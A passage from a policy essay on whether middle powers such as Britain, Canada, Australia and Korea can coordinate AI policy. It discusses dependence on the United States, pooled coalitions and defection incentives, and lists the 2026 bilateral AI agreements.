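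Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) is more optimistic about timing. It argues that middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do so. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, also from Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) sees an opportunity in Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and adds that a push for global guardrails needs the support of the United States and China, which is close to Leicht's second premise.

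### Depending on Washington on purpose

The United States Studies Centre, a think tank at the University of Sydney, argues for "managed dependence". It says an ally that can't avoid relying on American AI should accept this and negotiate the best terms it can, as many allies have long done in defence.

By aligning with one of the two AI superpowers, a small country can get the most advanced technology quickly, without paying to develop it. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) includes alignment among its four strategies for gaining more control over AI, and considers that it can be the most rational option for states with acute security threats or limited technical capacity. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further, arguing that the United States needs its allies to stay ahead of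 China and that they should help it in return for continued access.

The essay admits that securing the reward is the hard part, because an ally gives its help before it knows whether its access will continue. Chatham House warns that junior partners have little room for manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities change. Britain, one of Washington's closest allies, experienced this in September 2026. "Managed" therefore has to mean more than friendly. It could mean written notice before access ends, copies of important models that run on local machines, and a tested plan for switching to open-weight models. An agency would write and test that plan, which would also improve the country's fallback if access ended.

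### What a coalition would pool

Carney made the best-known case for coordination among middle powers in a speech at Davos in January 2026. Hague (2026), a former British foreign secretary, quotes the speech's central idea of "building coalitions that work", issue by issue, with partners who share enough common ground.

Brookings suggests that members could share large training runs, some research on foundation models, computing, energy investment, testing and carefully governed data, while each country kept control of how it used the results. Its most practical proposal is that they also pool demand by committing a fixed share of public purchasing to suppliers from member countries. Unlike a communiqué, a firm order gives a company something to borrow against. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, an Oxford proposal for joint development, shows why members would need to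 combine their resources. It estimates that the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent.

Safety gives members a further reason to act together. Suppose a concession from a lab would be worth 10 to each of twenty countries, and winning it would cost the country that bargains 30 in lost trade. No country would bargain alone, since it would have a net loss of 20. If all twenty shared the cost, each would pay 1.5 for a benefit of 10. Sharing the cost answers Leicht's complaint that safety advocates ask countries to use their own leverage for everyone else's benefit, provided the others pay their share.

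### Why members leave

The same arithmetic explains why coalitions are hard to hold together. Suppose three countries each negotiate with the same lab over a deal worth 100. If they negotiate separately, each gets 35, because the lab can turn to the others and so has a fallback worth 40. If they agree that none will sign alone, the lab's fallback drops to 20 and each country gets 45.

The lab can then offer one of them 50 to leave the coalition. That country gains 5, and the other two go back to 35. The lab now receives 50 + 65 + 65 = 180 instead of 3 × 55 = 165, so it gains 15 even after making the offer. Each country knows the others could accept such an offer, and none wants to be the last to sign. Leicht makes the same point about a paper by two safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, which proposes that middle powers threaten critical digital infrastructure to influence the United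 States. Any member of that coalition would earn a large reward by leaving it.

Brookings proposes a "contribution-for-access" rule, under which members can use shared computing, models and purchasing commitments only while they keep contributing. In the example, the rule works if a member would lose more than 5 by leaving. Members could still make their own deals with American or Chinese firms, as long as they didn't divert shared assets.

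Europe has tried both ways of organising such a venture. Airbus was set up as a company, with a balance sheet and binding orders from launch customers, and it became a world-class manufacturer. Gaia-X, a project for shared European data and cloud infrastructure, was set up as a standards association, with little capital and no product that any one party was responsible for, and it never produced a rival to the American cloud companies.

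The United States also has a coalition to offer. Pax Silica, its initiative to secure AI supply chains, had 24 signatories when Brookings wrote in September, including Japan, Korea and the European Union. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter under which countries couldn't combine membership with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was an AI organisation that China had launched in July, but the wording could also cover a club of middle powers. Reuters, which reported the undated draft, couldn't establish whether officials would send it. In November the United States and nine partners, including Australia, Korea and the United Kingdom but not Canada, signed a further declaration under the initiative, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *US, nine allies sign pact to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

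### What governments have signed since Davos

One adviser at the Ottawa meeting complained that Carney's speech had led to little meaningful follow-up. Activity increased in the autumn. The Cabinet Office records that Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, convened like-minded ministers on 18 September to discuss AI safety, and that Carney signed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the UN General Assembly three days later.

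| 2026 | Agreement | Parties | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Memorandum on AI safety and security | Australia, UK | Share research, testing methods and information on risks |
| October | Renewed AI security partnership | Canada, UK | Share information, work on common standards, explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations |
| November | Statement of intent on AI | Norway, UK | Explore cooperation on computing, defence and testing |
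| November | San Francisco Declaration | US and nine partners | Form working groups, protect sensitive technology and infrastructure |

Britain is a party to all four agreements, and none combines the leverage of several middle powers. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that it creates no rights or obligations. The declaration with the United States is also mild, since it imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). But it has five working groups and includes the country whose companies build the models, so ministries with few AI specialists may send them to those groups first.

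Patrick, writing for Carnegie on middle powers in general, thinks that their coalitions depend on common objectives, resources and domestic politics. On AI, their objectives already differ. Korea wants to sell chips and catch up with the frontier, Australia wants data centres and protection from incidents like the Medicare one, and Canada wants customers for its own AI companies. Lindsay Newman further objects, in *The table Carney wants a seat at?* (2026), that private firms rather than states now write the rules of the AI era. A strong counterexample came in June 2026, when a single government letter took two of the world's best models off the market. But her objection has more force against middle powers, none of which has sent a letter with that effect.

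The institutes in Australia, Canada and Korea could start by drafting one standard clause on access, a step small enough that no member would gain much by leaving. The clause would cover how early a lab supplies a model, in what form, and how much notice it must give before stopping. Each government would then ask for that clause in every new memorandum and data-centre contract. A lab might still refuse, but once it had accepted the clause in one country, it would struggle to argue that the same wording was unworkable in another.
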